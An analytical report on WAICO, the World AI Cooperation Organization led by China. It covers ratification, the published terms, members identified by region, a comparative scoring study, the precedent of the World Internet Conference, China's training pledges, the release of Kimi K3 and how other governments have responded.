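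The conference gave the project a launch date, an audience and an occasion for the signing. But Li was announcing a decision that his government had already made, and some of the later promotion took place at APEC and the UN. Caixin Global (2026), in an AI-generated summary of its own reporting, states that work on the organisation sped up after China and Zambia promoted capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. China's diplomats could probably have founded WAICO without the conference, though perhaps with fewer ministers present.

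### Signed, but ratified by few

Xi announced at the 2026 conference that WAICO had come into being, but it did not yet exist in law. A state is bound by a treaty only once it has ratified it, or used an equivalent procedure such as acceptance, and the treaty is in force. Until then, signing normally creates little more than a duty not to undermine the treaty. A founding treaty usually takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it or given equivalent consent.

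China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, voted to do so on 6 November 2026. The same meeting passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities and revised the Water Law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, nearly four months after Xi's announcement, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the early ratification showed China's "sincere willingness and firm commitment" to setting up the organisation. Guo spoke of the organisation as still in preparation and promised to keep working to turn it into a functioning body, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, in remarks carried by Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

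Russia followed within two weeks. On 18 November its government published a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to the state news agency Sputnik in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. The instruction to notify Beijing suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original and records who has joined. The decree came out the day leaders gathered in Shenzhen for the APEC summit, which China was hosting, so Moscow may have timed it as a courtesy.

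The Russian procedure also gives a small clue about the treaty's contents. Russia's law on treaties requires parliament to ratify any agreement that lets an international organisation make decisions binding on Russia, but here the government acted by decree. If it followed that law, its lawyers must have concluded that WAICO won't be able to make decisions that bind its members.

That makes two known consents among 38 founders, from the host and one of its closest partners. They are little evidence of how committed the other 36 are. But four months is a short time for most parliaments to approve a treaty, and a government may have ratified without the international press noticing.

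### What the agreement covers

The full text of the agreement was not readily available in Chinese, English or Russian in early December 2026, although a government may have posted it. Official summaries cover very little beyond the organisation's legal status and purposes.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with headquarters in Shanghai. "Independent" means that it will be outside the UN system, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", almost the same words Xi had used at APEC.

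Accounts from Russia and its neighbours are a little more practical. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three objectives: wider cooperation, better access to AI technologies and services, and AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. Sputnik gives the same three in nearly the same words, so both may be paraphrasing the agreement or a common official summary. The RCC notice adds three functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. If harmonised standards meant that members accepted the same tests for a medical AI product, for example, a company could sell it in every member country without repeating the tests, and companies that already met the standard would have a head start.

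None of these summaries describes how WAICO is structured. Most intergovernmental bodies have an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a secretariat, and WAICO may well have the same. According to Caixin Global's summary, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered at the conference to host a regional office for Central Asia, so at least one founder expects the organisation to have branches.

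The voting rules are just as unclear, and they will determine how far WAICO can act against China's wishes. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based lender that opened in 2016 on China's initiative, votes depend mainly on how much capital each member has contributed. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. If WAICO instead gave each member one vote, as the UN General Assembly does, African members would have about a third of the votes and China would have one of 38. Requiring consensus, as many organisations prefer to do, would give every member a veto.

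Funding could matter more than all of this. Members might pay in proportion to the size of their economies, contribute voluntarily, or leave the host to cover most of the budget. Several of the founders are among the world's poorest countries and are unlikely to contribute much. If the secretariat depended on an annual grant from the Chinese government, it would find it hard to publish, for example, an unfavourable safety assessment of a Chinese model, whatever its voting rules.

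Guo said that China hoped more countries would join. The published summaries don't cover whether existing members would vote on an applicant, whether latecomers would have the same rights as founders, or whether a member could leave. They also omit the number of ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, so it is impossible to tell from the public statements how close WAICO is to existing in law.

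The Chinese legislature probably received answers to most of these questions, because the State Council normally submits an explanation of a treaty's main provisions when it asks the Standing Committee to ratify it. Xinhua's report on the vote does not quote an explanation. The decision, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence that identifies the agreement by its title and the date and place of signature.

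### The members

The available reports give a nearly complete count of signatories by region, but not a complete list of names. TNW, relying on Reuters, named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Those add up to 28, so the 12 Asian countries presumably don't include China. Other announcements supply 18 more names. Two of these, Cameroon and Ethiopia, appear only in Caixin Global's machine-written summary and are less certain than the rest.

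| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed later | Members identified by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13 | 3 | Brunei, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 3 | 1 | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |
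| Unidentified | – | 1 | – |
| Total | 29 | 9 | 24 |

WAICO's members include China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia, which are among the world's nine most populous countries. But China is the only member whose companies build models close to the most advanced in the world, so it would have to supply most of the models, chips and expertise that members exchange.

The United States, Canada, Mexico, Britain and every member of the European Union are absent, unless one of them is the only unidentified signatory outside Asia and Africa, which is very unlikely. Absences in Asia are less certain, because five of the Asian founders remain unnamed. None of the announcements mentions India, Japan or South Korea, and the Chinese foreign ministry is unlikely to have singled out Laos and left out India if India had signed. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt, because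 the ministry's account of the July ceremony names no African signatory, and eight of the 13 African members are still unidentified.

### A map drawn before the signing

A month before the ceremony, Guey, Bougault and three colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO with 14 other international texts and bodies on AI to try to work out what kind of organisation it would be. WAICO had not yet done anything they could study, so they compared who may join, how much of an organisation exists, and which principles it favours.

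For the last of these they read a founding text for each case and scored its emphasis on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the scores go into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A high score on the first scale means that a text mostly stresses the freedom of states and access to technology, while a low score means that it mostly stresses rights and the control of risk. A second scale measures breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. A third, called formalization, gives an organisation one point for each of five things it already has: a secretariat, a budget, a published charter, voting rules and a settled list of members.

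| Text or body | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI, 2025 | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
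| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

WAICO shares the highest orientation score with the statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and India. But BRICS limits its membership, while WAICO is supposed to admit any sovereign state. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership with a development-first agenda and no test of political values. Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), founded in 2020, expect members to share a commitment to human rights and democracy. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will probably work as a meeting place where developing countries agree on positions to take into larger forums.

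The index is lopsided, which weakens the claim that the niche is empty. It adds points for three principles and subtracts them for two, so scores can run from −2 to +3. A text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development, although it favoured none of them. UNESCO's recommendation, from a UN agency open to nearly every state, scores +1, half a point below China's own Initiative, which the study places inside the niche. Half a point is the smallest step on the scale, so if a second reader had marked UNESCO's text one step higher on sovereignty or one step lower on safety, it would have matched the Initiative and the niche would have looked less empty.

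Guey and colleagues acknowledge that others may score the cases differently and that they did not formally test whether separate coders would agree. They have released their data so that others can score the cases themselves. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University, a leading state university in Beijing, and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. Many of the scores depend on judgment, and a team in Washington or Brussels might well have judged the Chinese texts less generously, though that doesn't make the scores wrong.

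WAICO's score also rests entirely on what the Chinese government had published about its intentions. The paper acknowledges this and notes that early declarations tend to be less specific than finished laws. The comparison is therefore between China's hopes for a new body and the legal text of the EU AI Act.

They also respond to the objection that they left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership and a long-standing mission to connect poorer countries. They argue that it is a technical agency and would fall near the middle of their scale, but they did not code it, so this is a prediction. The niche is therefore narrow, with room only for a general-purpose AI organisation that sets no political conditions for membership, which still fairly describes what China has proposed.

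WAICO's low formalization score may already be out of date. The organisation now has a defined list of members, which would probably raise the score from 1 to 2, though the list is not easily available. It cannot earn the points for a secretariat, a budget and voting rules until it announces them.

### How the predictions have held up

Before WAICO had members, Guey and colleagues predicted that it would attract mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. They also expected it to set no political or values-based condition for joining and to share few members with GPAI.

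The first prediction has come true. At least 29 of the 38 founders are in Africa or Asia, and none of the 24 identified members belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Brunei is rich, but mainly from oil and gas. A few members also have ties to the other camp. Brazil, China and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and Georgia was among the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the study counts among the clubs with a values test.

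The membership fits well with the prediction about conditions for joining. Members include Brazil and Belarus, as well as Georgia and Iran, so they were clearly not chosen by type of government, and the published summary mentions no such test. Confirming this would require the treaty's article on admission, because a treaty without a written test of values can still let existing members reject an applicant they dislike. Limiting membership to sovereign states is also a political condition, one that would exclude Taiwan.

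GPAI has 28 member countries, plus the European Union. Two of them, Brazil and Serbia, are known to have signed the WAICO agreement. If 38 of the UN's 193 member states had joined WAICO at random, about five or six would also have been GPAI members, and an overlap of two or fewer would have occurred only about one time in twenty. The overlap is therefore small, as predicted, provided few of the 14 unidentified founders belong to GPAI. Senegal and Singapore are the GPAI members to look for among them. If every unidentified founder that could be a GPAI member were one, the overlap would be nine and the prediction would have failed.

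All three predictions came true, but the test was fairly easy. Reports about which regions China had invited were already available by June 2026, and the paper mentions them. The third prediction also follows largely from the first, since GPAI's members are mostly rich countries. The paper treats a low overlap as evidence that states chose sides for themselves, but the membership list can't show that, because China may have put most of its effort into persuading countries that were likely to agree. The results do establish that WAICO's actual members resemble the ones its founding statements were aimed at, which was not certain in advance.

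### The precedent of the World Internet Conference

China has turned an annual technology event into an international organisation before. The World Internet Conference, hosted by the Cyberspace Administration and the Zhejiang provincial government, has met in Wuzhen since November 2014. At the first meeting, someone slid a draft joint statement under the guests' hotel doors overnight. It affirmed each country's right to develop, use and govern the internet in its own way, which Xi calls cyber sovereignty. Some guests objected, and the organisers did not mention the statement on the final day. The hosts in Shanghai have avoided similar embarrassment by issuing their declarations without asking anyone to sign.

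The Wuzhen conference then grew much as the Shanghai conference has. In 2015 Xi spoke there to an audience that included the prime ministers of Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The organisers set up an international advisory council and published a Wuzhen Initiative on internet governance. Fadi Chehadé, then head of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, praised the initiative and later agreed to co-chair an advisory committee. Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google attended in 2017. On 12 July 2022 the event became an international organisation, also called the World Internet Conference.

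The change gave the event a permanent institution, and the summits have continued every November since. The organisation has adapted, making AI its main subject by 2023, but it has had little visible effect on how the internet works. ICANN still coordinates domain names, and the engineers who wrote the internet's technical protocols before 2014 still do so through their own associations. Many governments have tightened their control over what their citizens can see online, but they did so for their own reasons rather than because of the meetings in Wuzhen. If WAICO followed the same course, it would hold well-attended annual meetings and publish regular statements while other bodies, or the companies themselves, set the rules that developers follow.

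There are good reasons to expect WAICO to develop differently from the World Internet Conference, though. The World Internet Conference's members are companies, research institutes, associations and individuals, not states bound by a treaty, and they can leave without diplomatic consequences. WAICO's members are states, which could owe it money, send it diplomats and have to explain themselves if they withdrew. The organisation in Wuzhen also grew out of its own event, while WAICO is separate from the World AI Conference and could continue if Shanghai stopped holding it. And the internet already had well-established technical bodies when China began promoting its own forum, whereas international standards for AI, especially for agents, are at a much earlier stage, so a new organisation has more chance of influencing them.

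Unlike Shanghai, Wuzhen had the advantage of attracting the heads of the leading American companies. A body that doesn't include the United States has no direct authority over OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, however strong its treaty.

A closer legal precedent is the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, a dispute-settlement treaty body that China also initiated. More than 30 countries signed its convention in May 2025, and it was in force by the end of August. Four months after WAICO's signing ceremony, neither China nor Russia had announced that the WAICO agreement had taken effect.

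## What China offers developing countries and what it gains

Few of the governments that signed the WAICO agreement have a sizeable AI industry, and the day after the signing Xi Jinping offered them practical help beyond membership. According to the official *Full text* of Xi's speech (2026), he pledged that over the next five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, develop AI application cooperation centres with six regional groups, and enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. In return, China can hope for political support, customers for its AI companies and more influence over technical standards.

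### The July 2026 pledges

Xi announced the pledges without giving a budget or saying which countries or people would be eligible. The training pledge is the easiest to check because it includes a number. Danil Kerimi, vice-chair of an oversight committee at the UN's intellectual property agency, made this point to Wu (2026) of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, calling the figure "a real number that will have to be met".

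Existing courses give some idea of who might get a place. China's science ministry accepts foreigners for its courses if they have work experience and are not already working or studying in China. A seminar on the digital economy in August 2026 had 25 places for people who could follow classes in English. The age limit was 50 for senior officials and 45 for junior ones, according to the Wuhan Research Institute of Posts and Telecommunications' *发展中国家ICT技术推动下的数字经济转型研修班项目简介表*.

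The plan for the centres is much vaguer. The partners Xi named are the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic group. These groups cover most of the developing world, and some countries belong to more than one (Egypt belongs to three). But Xi did not say where the centres would be or what they would do, and "develop" could mean opening a new centre or expanding an existing one. Either a laboratory with its own computers or a basic office would fulfil the pledge.

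The weather system, called MAZU after a Chinese sea goddess, could do the most direct good. Fortune (2026) describes the offer as access to a Chinese-developed tool, but a national weather service also needs local measurements, forecasters who understand the system's errors, and a way to reach people in the path of a flood. Once China names the 30 countries, outsiders could check whether each one has all of these.

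Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" but did not promise that any particular model would stay free to download. That decision is primarily up to the companies that own the models, although the government could forbid a release.

### What 5,000 places amount to

The pledge of 5,000 places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year, covers developing countries in general. If the places were divided evenly among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, developing countries' main bloc at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year. WAICO is smaller, with 29 founding members in July 2026 and 38 members by that November. If all the places went to the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. Even seven or eight places a year might reach most of the officials who ever have to deal with AI in Dominica, which has about 70,000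 people, but they would hardly be noticeable in Indonesia or Pakistan, which each have well over 200 million.

A course held in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026 gives an example of what a training place might involve. It had 21 participants from 12 countries and 18 lecturers, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). The subjects included steelmaking, seismic exploration, machine vision, healthcare robots and AI standards. Four of the speakers came from TikTok's owner ByteDance, the model developer MiniMax, the phone maker OPPO and the telecoms company FiberHome. Another, from Fudan University's School of Marxism, spoke about AI and China's model of governance. China would have to run nearly 50 courses of this size a year to fill 1,000 places.

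Two weeks of lectures on so many subjects could help an official write a tender for a hospital AI system, ask a supplier better questions or know whom to contact in Shanghai, but they won't make the official an engineer. Training also can't make up for missing hardware. At the 2025 conference, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that all of Africa had less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity and fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models, China Daily (2025) reported. Trainees from countries without GPUs will have to rent computing power from abroad, and may well rent it from a company that sent a speaker to the course.

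The places would also be cheap to provide. The Fujian Department of Science and Technology's *福建省科学技术厅转发科技部国际合作司关于发布2026年度发展中国家技术培训班项目申报指南的通知* (2026) reprints the science ministry's 2026 guidelines for its existing courses. For most trainees, the guidelines allow 360 yuan a day for teaching, 190 for food and 150 for pocket money. That comes to 10,500 yuan (about $1,500) over the minimum 15 days, and trainees pay for their own flights. If hotels and staff doubled that cost, 5,000 places would cost roughly 105 million yuan ($15 million) over five years. The new places may follow different rules, but the cost is unlikely to be many times higher unless the courses are much longer.

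This fits China's recent practice. Three weeks before the speech, Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) noted that the government's white paper on global governance contained no major new financial commitments. It also described a shift from heavy state spending on the Belt and Road to smaller, more targeted projects.

### What happened to the earlier promises

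China had made a smaller and more precise promise at a UN meeting in September 2024. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi (2024) announced a capacity-building plan under which China would hold "10 AI workshops and seminars" by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

The Chinese government has held three workshops in its series on AI capacity building. It hosted the first with the UN in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China and UN collaborate on AI capacity building at Shanghai workshop* (2024). Nearly 40 countries took part, but the workshop ended before Wang Yi made the promise. The second brought 37 representatives of 35 developing countries to Tsinghua University for six days in May 2025, according to Zhao's *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*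 (2025). Officials from over 20 countries attended the third, in Shanghai in October 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025).

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, gave a matching total in May 2026. *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Minlu Zhang, 2026) quotes his figures for a group of UN member states led by China and Zambia: three workshops in China and four open meetings over two years, with nearly 200 representatives. The workshops and meetings together total seven, though some may have taken place after the deadline.

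Courses run by other bodies could fill the gap. The World Internet Conference and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, held AI training in June 2025 (China Daily, 2025). A BRICS scholarship for industry and telecommunications trained 30 people from 22 countries that August and September, according to Sina's *2026金砖国家新工业"金鹭"卓越奖学金项目启动报名* (2026). However, Wang Yi listed short and medium-term training programmes separately from the ten workshops, so counting these courses towards the ten would be generous.

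China held two of the promised workshops on a strict count, three if the earlier one is included, and possibly ten on a loose count. In the June 2026 white paper, published by CGTN, the government claims to have implemented the plan but refers only to "multiple" workshops. It would probably have given the number if it had held ten.

China has done better with longer courses. It announced the BRICS scholarship on 6 July 2025, and the first course began less than eight weeks later. In April 2026 nearly 40 people from 16 countries and regions, including mainland China and Hong Kong, started a course in Hong Kong on AI and cybersecurity, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). *International experts dive deep into China's industrial AI* (He Qi, 2026) reported that in June a Shanghai research institute began 15 days of training in industrial AI for experts from ten countries and regions.

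These courses make it harder to credit the conference with the new places. In February 2026 the science ministry was already planning at least 100 courses for developing countries that year, each with 20 or more trainees, and AI was the first of five subject areas. If AI received a fifth of the courses, that ministry alone would supply about 400 places a year without Xi's promise. The 1,000 places a year he promised could be a large expansion, or could partly relabel training that China would have offered anyway. Nobody outside the government can tell without a published baseline. China had also made its earlier promises at the UN and at a BRICS summit, so it did not need the conference to start an aid programme of this kind.

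### What China gets back

The first aim in the science ministry's guidelines for the courses is to serve China's overall diplomacy. Another is to publicise the country's scientific achievements and its experience of modernisation. Organisers must send the ministry publicity material about each course.

China gains some political benefits immediately. Zhao's article about the second workshop opened with foreign officials praising China's leadership. Botswana's government newspaper, the Botswana Daily News, printed Xinhua's account of the 2026 speech as *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026), including the pledges and foreign leaders' praise for China at the opening ceremony.

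Diplomatic support is worth more to China than favourable press coverage, but the training explains little of it. According to Wang Yi, 143 states co-sponsored the UN resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024, two months before the first workshop. Only 37 countries besides China had signed the WAICO agreement by November 2026, 28 of them at the July ceremony. Developing countries evidently liked the idea of help with AI before they had received any from these workshops, and most of them have so far not joined the Chinese-led organisation.

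Influence over standards would take longer to build. Each country participating in an International Organization for Standardization committee has one vote on a draft, so Rwanda's vote can count as much as Germany's. The trainees in Shanghai in April heard from a director at China's electronics standards institute. One of them might plausibly support a Chinese draft later, or copy a Chinese standard into a public tender, but a two-week course held in 2026 is unlikely to have changed many votes yet.

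China's largest gain is probably commercial. The entrepreneur Alvin Wang Graylin visited the 2026 conference for the Asia Society, an American policy institute, and found that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants. Foreign demand has become their main source of growth, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Rogier Creemers told Zheng that China hopes to create overseas markets for its technology by encouraging the rest of the world to adopt its models.

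Companies compete for these markets across the whole AI "stack", from chips and data centres to cloud services, models and applications. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also wrote for the Asia Society, told Zheng that China has a significant advantage in the Global South because its technology costs less and because Huawei and others have already built much of the digital infrastructure there. But practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and Chinese companies are short of advanced hardware for serving their own users. So for now, China can export models and cloud services more easily than large numbers of AI chips.

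Chinese publications rarely separate aid from sales. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a state newspaper, listed Xi's pledges and then immediately described China as the world's "most active and fastest-growing supplier of large models". An essay from the World Internet Conference (2026) gives these examples of cooperation: a 5,300-hectare drone-assisted farming project in Mozambique, mining systems in Tajikistan and urban security systems in Pakistan. It does not specify which were gifts and which were sales.

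### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day of the WAICO signing. The company claimed it was the world's biggest open model, according to Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026). Zheng reports that it came with an MIT licence, which allows other companies to sell it. When Xi praised open source the next day, his audience had a recent example, and Moonshot had the attention of delegations from around the world. DigiChina calls the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference but offers no direct evidence of an arrangement.

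Moonshot can make money from Kimi K3 while giving it away because few users can run a model of this size. A ministry in Togo could download it for free but would need a cluster of expensive chips to use it. Most users in poorer countries will instead send their requests to somebody else's data centre and pay for what they use. Moonshot sells that service, but the licence also lets American and European cloud companies with the right hardware sell it, so the users that openness attracts may pay those companies instead.

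A government that adopted Kimi K3 to avoid relying on the United States might still rely indirectly on American chips. Triolo writes that Moonshot, the model's developer, has allegedly used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, and he expects the company to keep training its main models on Nvidia hardware if it can get enough.

Adoption is difficult to measure. The article in the Botswana newspaper reports over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, which is more than the number of people in the world. Automated systems often download the same model many times, so the total is a poor measure of how many ministries, hospitals or businesses use the models.

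### Dependence and the alternatives

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on the Chinese technology stack, particularly while there are no cheap, open American alternatives. Schaefer expects WAICO to push the Global South towards the same dependence. Schaefer thinks Xi is betting that an organisation in Shanghai will appeal to countries that can't afford the best American models and are wary of following rules they did not write. Schaefer considers this a better offer than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before deciding that it is working.

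Open-weight models are poorly suited to creating dependence, because Moonshot cannot take back a copy that a customer has downloaded, and engineers can often replace one model with another fairly quickly. Users do need new versions, however, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting exports of its most advanced models, which could leave foreign users with an outdated copy. Leaving a cloud service that holds a government's records, or a data centre built around Huawei's chips, is much harder than switching models because it means moving data, rewriting software and retraining staff. Schaefer's argument is therefore more persuasive about cloud services and hardware than about the models themselves.

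Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the Asia Society's collection, sees China's openness as a long-term strategy. Loke traces it to 2018, when American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE convinced Chinese leaders that they needed to make core technologies at home while keeping their links with innovators abroad. China gains business and picks up ideas from foreign users by being a reliable and fairly cheap supplier. Loke considers it "almost beside the point" whether future models have open weights, because China's commitment extends to sharing know-how, infrastructure and other resources.

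That may be true for a strategist in Beijing, but for a university in Lusaka the free weights provide most of the value. A general commitment to share know-how is also much harder to enforce. Graylin found that openness had more to do with commerce than with politics, and laboratory leaders said Alibaba kept some of its models more closed for business reasons. Other companies could do the same if giving models away stopped paying.

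Johanna Costigan, also in DigiChina, points out that policymakers in Washington, who are inclined to dismiss Chinese talk of public goods for the Global South, aren't its intended audience. A country without a leading AI laboratory will depend on foreign technology, and having a second supplier gives it some bargaining power even if it trusts neither. Costigan does not take China's promises at face value.

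### Self-interest and delivery

Much of this can fairly be called positioning, since the science ministry itself puts diplomacy first, but developing countries may still benefit. A flood warning that reached a village in time would be worth having whatever Beijing hoped to gain from it. American food aid, similarly, helped American farmers sell their surplus and also fed people who would otherwise have gone hungry. Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, offered a more useful standard than China's motives at the May 2026 meeting that Fu chaired. He said capacity building "is not a transfer, it is a partnership" and should follow each country's own priorities. By that standard, a lecture on business models for AI smartphones looks rather like marketing.

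Whether the pledge is more than positioning depends on what China delivers, and China could make that easy to check. It could publish how many of the 5,000 places it fills each year, excluding courses that existed before July 2026. It could name the 30 countries and report which of their weather services are issuing warnings with MAZU. It could also publish the six centres' budgets and let local researchers apply to use their computers. If a white paper in 2031 instead reports only that China held "multiple" training courses, it will be hard to argue that the pledge was much more than positioning.

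## How other governments have responded

The conference's most visible effect on foreign governments is the WAICO agreement, which 37 countries besides China had signed by November 2026. Its influence on the language governments use about AI is harder to establish, because most of the wording that later texts share with the Action Plan was already in use before July 2025. There is very little sign that any government regulates, tests or buys AI differently because of the conference.

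### Wording older than the Action Plan

BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, 20 days before Li Qiang announced the Action Plan. The two texts have much the same aims, including a central role for the UN, respect for sovereignty and help for developing countries, but the Action Plan can't have caused the earlier statement. China belongs to BRICS and presumably helped negotiate the statement, so its 2023 Initiative or the 2024 Shanghai Declaration may have had some influence. The drafters of the Action Plan may equally have reused ideas that China's BRICS partners had just accepted.

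| Text | Date | Role for the UN | Capacity building | Mentions the Action Plan or WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS statement on AI | 6 July 2025 | Central | Yes | No (earlier than both) |
| Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | "Main channel" | Yes | Does not mention WAICO |
| UN resolution on the panel and dialogue | August 2025 | Creates two UN bodies | Yes | No |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organization statement on AI | 1 September 2025 | Central | Yes | No |
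| APEC forum statement, Chengdu | 24 July 2026 | None | Yes | No |

The UN resolution is a less obvious case. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue a month after the Action Plan had backed them, but governments had already promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy from September 2024. The Assembly adopted its resolution on AI capacity building even earlier, in July 2024. China proposed that resolution, so it is a good example of Chinese influence, but Chinese diplomats exercised that influence at the UN in New York rather than through the conference.

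The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's declaration on AI came late enough that it could be a response to Li's speech. Xi Jinping hosted the group's leaders in Tianjin five weeks after the speech, and nine of them signed the declaration, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives in English. They welcomed China's 2024 capacity-building plan and a Russian AI conference, and agreed to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". Xi used the same three terms to describe WAICO at the APEC summit two months later, but he had also used them at a Politburo study session in April 2025, before the Action Plan existed.

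Neither that declaration nor the AI passages of the main summit declaration mention the Action Plan or WAICO. The omission is surprising because China hosted the summit and most of the guests were close partners. The leaders did "take note" of proposals for an AI mechanism of their own, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging an idea without endorsing it. China may have decided that WAICO was not ready for a public endorsement.

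China has a harder time winning support in APEC, which includes the United States and works by consensus. At the summit in South Korea where Xi presented WAICO, APEC leaders adopted a five-year AI programme (APEC, 2025). Donald Trump had left before the summit began, but analysts still saw American preferences in the leaders' main declaration, which omitted the usual references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, according to GDN Online.

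China had the advantage of hosting APEC in 2026. On 23 July, three days after the conference closed, ministers meeting in Chengdu adopted a statement on digital technology, as reported in Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). The next day, a separate forum issued a statement on AI, which APEC (2026) summarises as encouraging cooperation in four areas, starting with secure development. The full text is on the Cyberspace Administration's website (中国网信网, *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明*, 2026).

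Much of the Chengdu statement would suit Washington better than Beijing. It praises market-oriented policies and supports open-source models with strong safeguards and respect for intellectual property. The Action Plan called for "lawful, orderly and free" data transfers, while the Chengdu statement promises to promote data flows across borders and build the trust of consumers and businesses, which has been APEC's standard formula for years. The statement welcomes capacity building but commits members to APEC's own 2025 programme.

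Chinese state media nevertheless presented the two meetings as one process. The state broadcaster CCTV described AI cooperation as moving "from Shanghai to Chengdu" and listed Xi's training pledge and weather system in its report on the APEC forum. It also quoted the head of APEC's secretariat, Eduardo Pedrosa, who stressed that APEC did not intend to impose a single set of standards on its members. The leaders adopted another technology statement in Shenzhen that November, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026).

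So even the weakest kind of effect is hard to show, because governments that already agreed with China used similar language before the Action Plan, and a wider group that included the United States used its own language instead.

### Why states joined WAICO

Brazil has given the clearest public explanation. According to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), a joint statement by Brazil's science, foreign affairs and innovation ministries said WAICO was meant to narrow gaps in access to AI and to let members coordinate strategy, share good practice and do research together, including on open-source systems. These practical aims are close to what China had advertised.

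Brazil has joined the new organisation but also belongs to the Western-led GPAI, and in June 2026 France invited it to the G7 summit as a partner country. A government that wants access to research, models and meetings has good reason to accept every invitation, particularly when the new organisation has not announced a membership fee.

Indonesia's reasons are less well documented. It sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign, which suggests that it sees WAICO mainly as a matter of investment and industry. Joining also gives Indonesia another place to negotiate terms, which fits its recent behaviour in other fields. It became a full member of BRICS in January 2025 while applying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has written its own AI principles.

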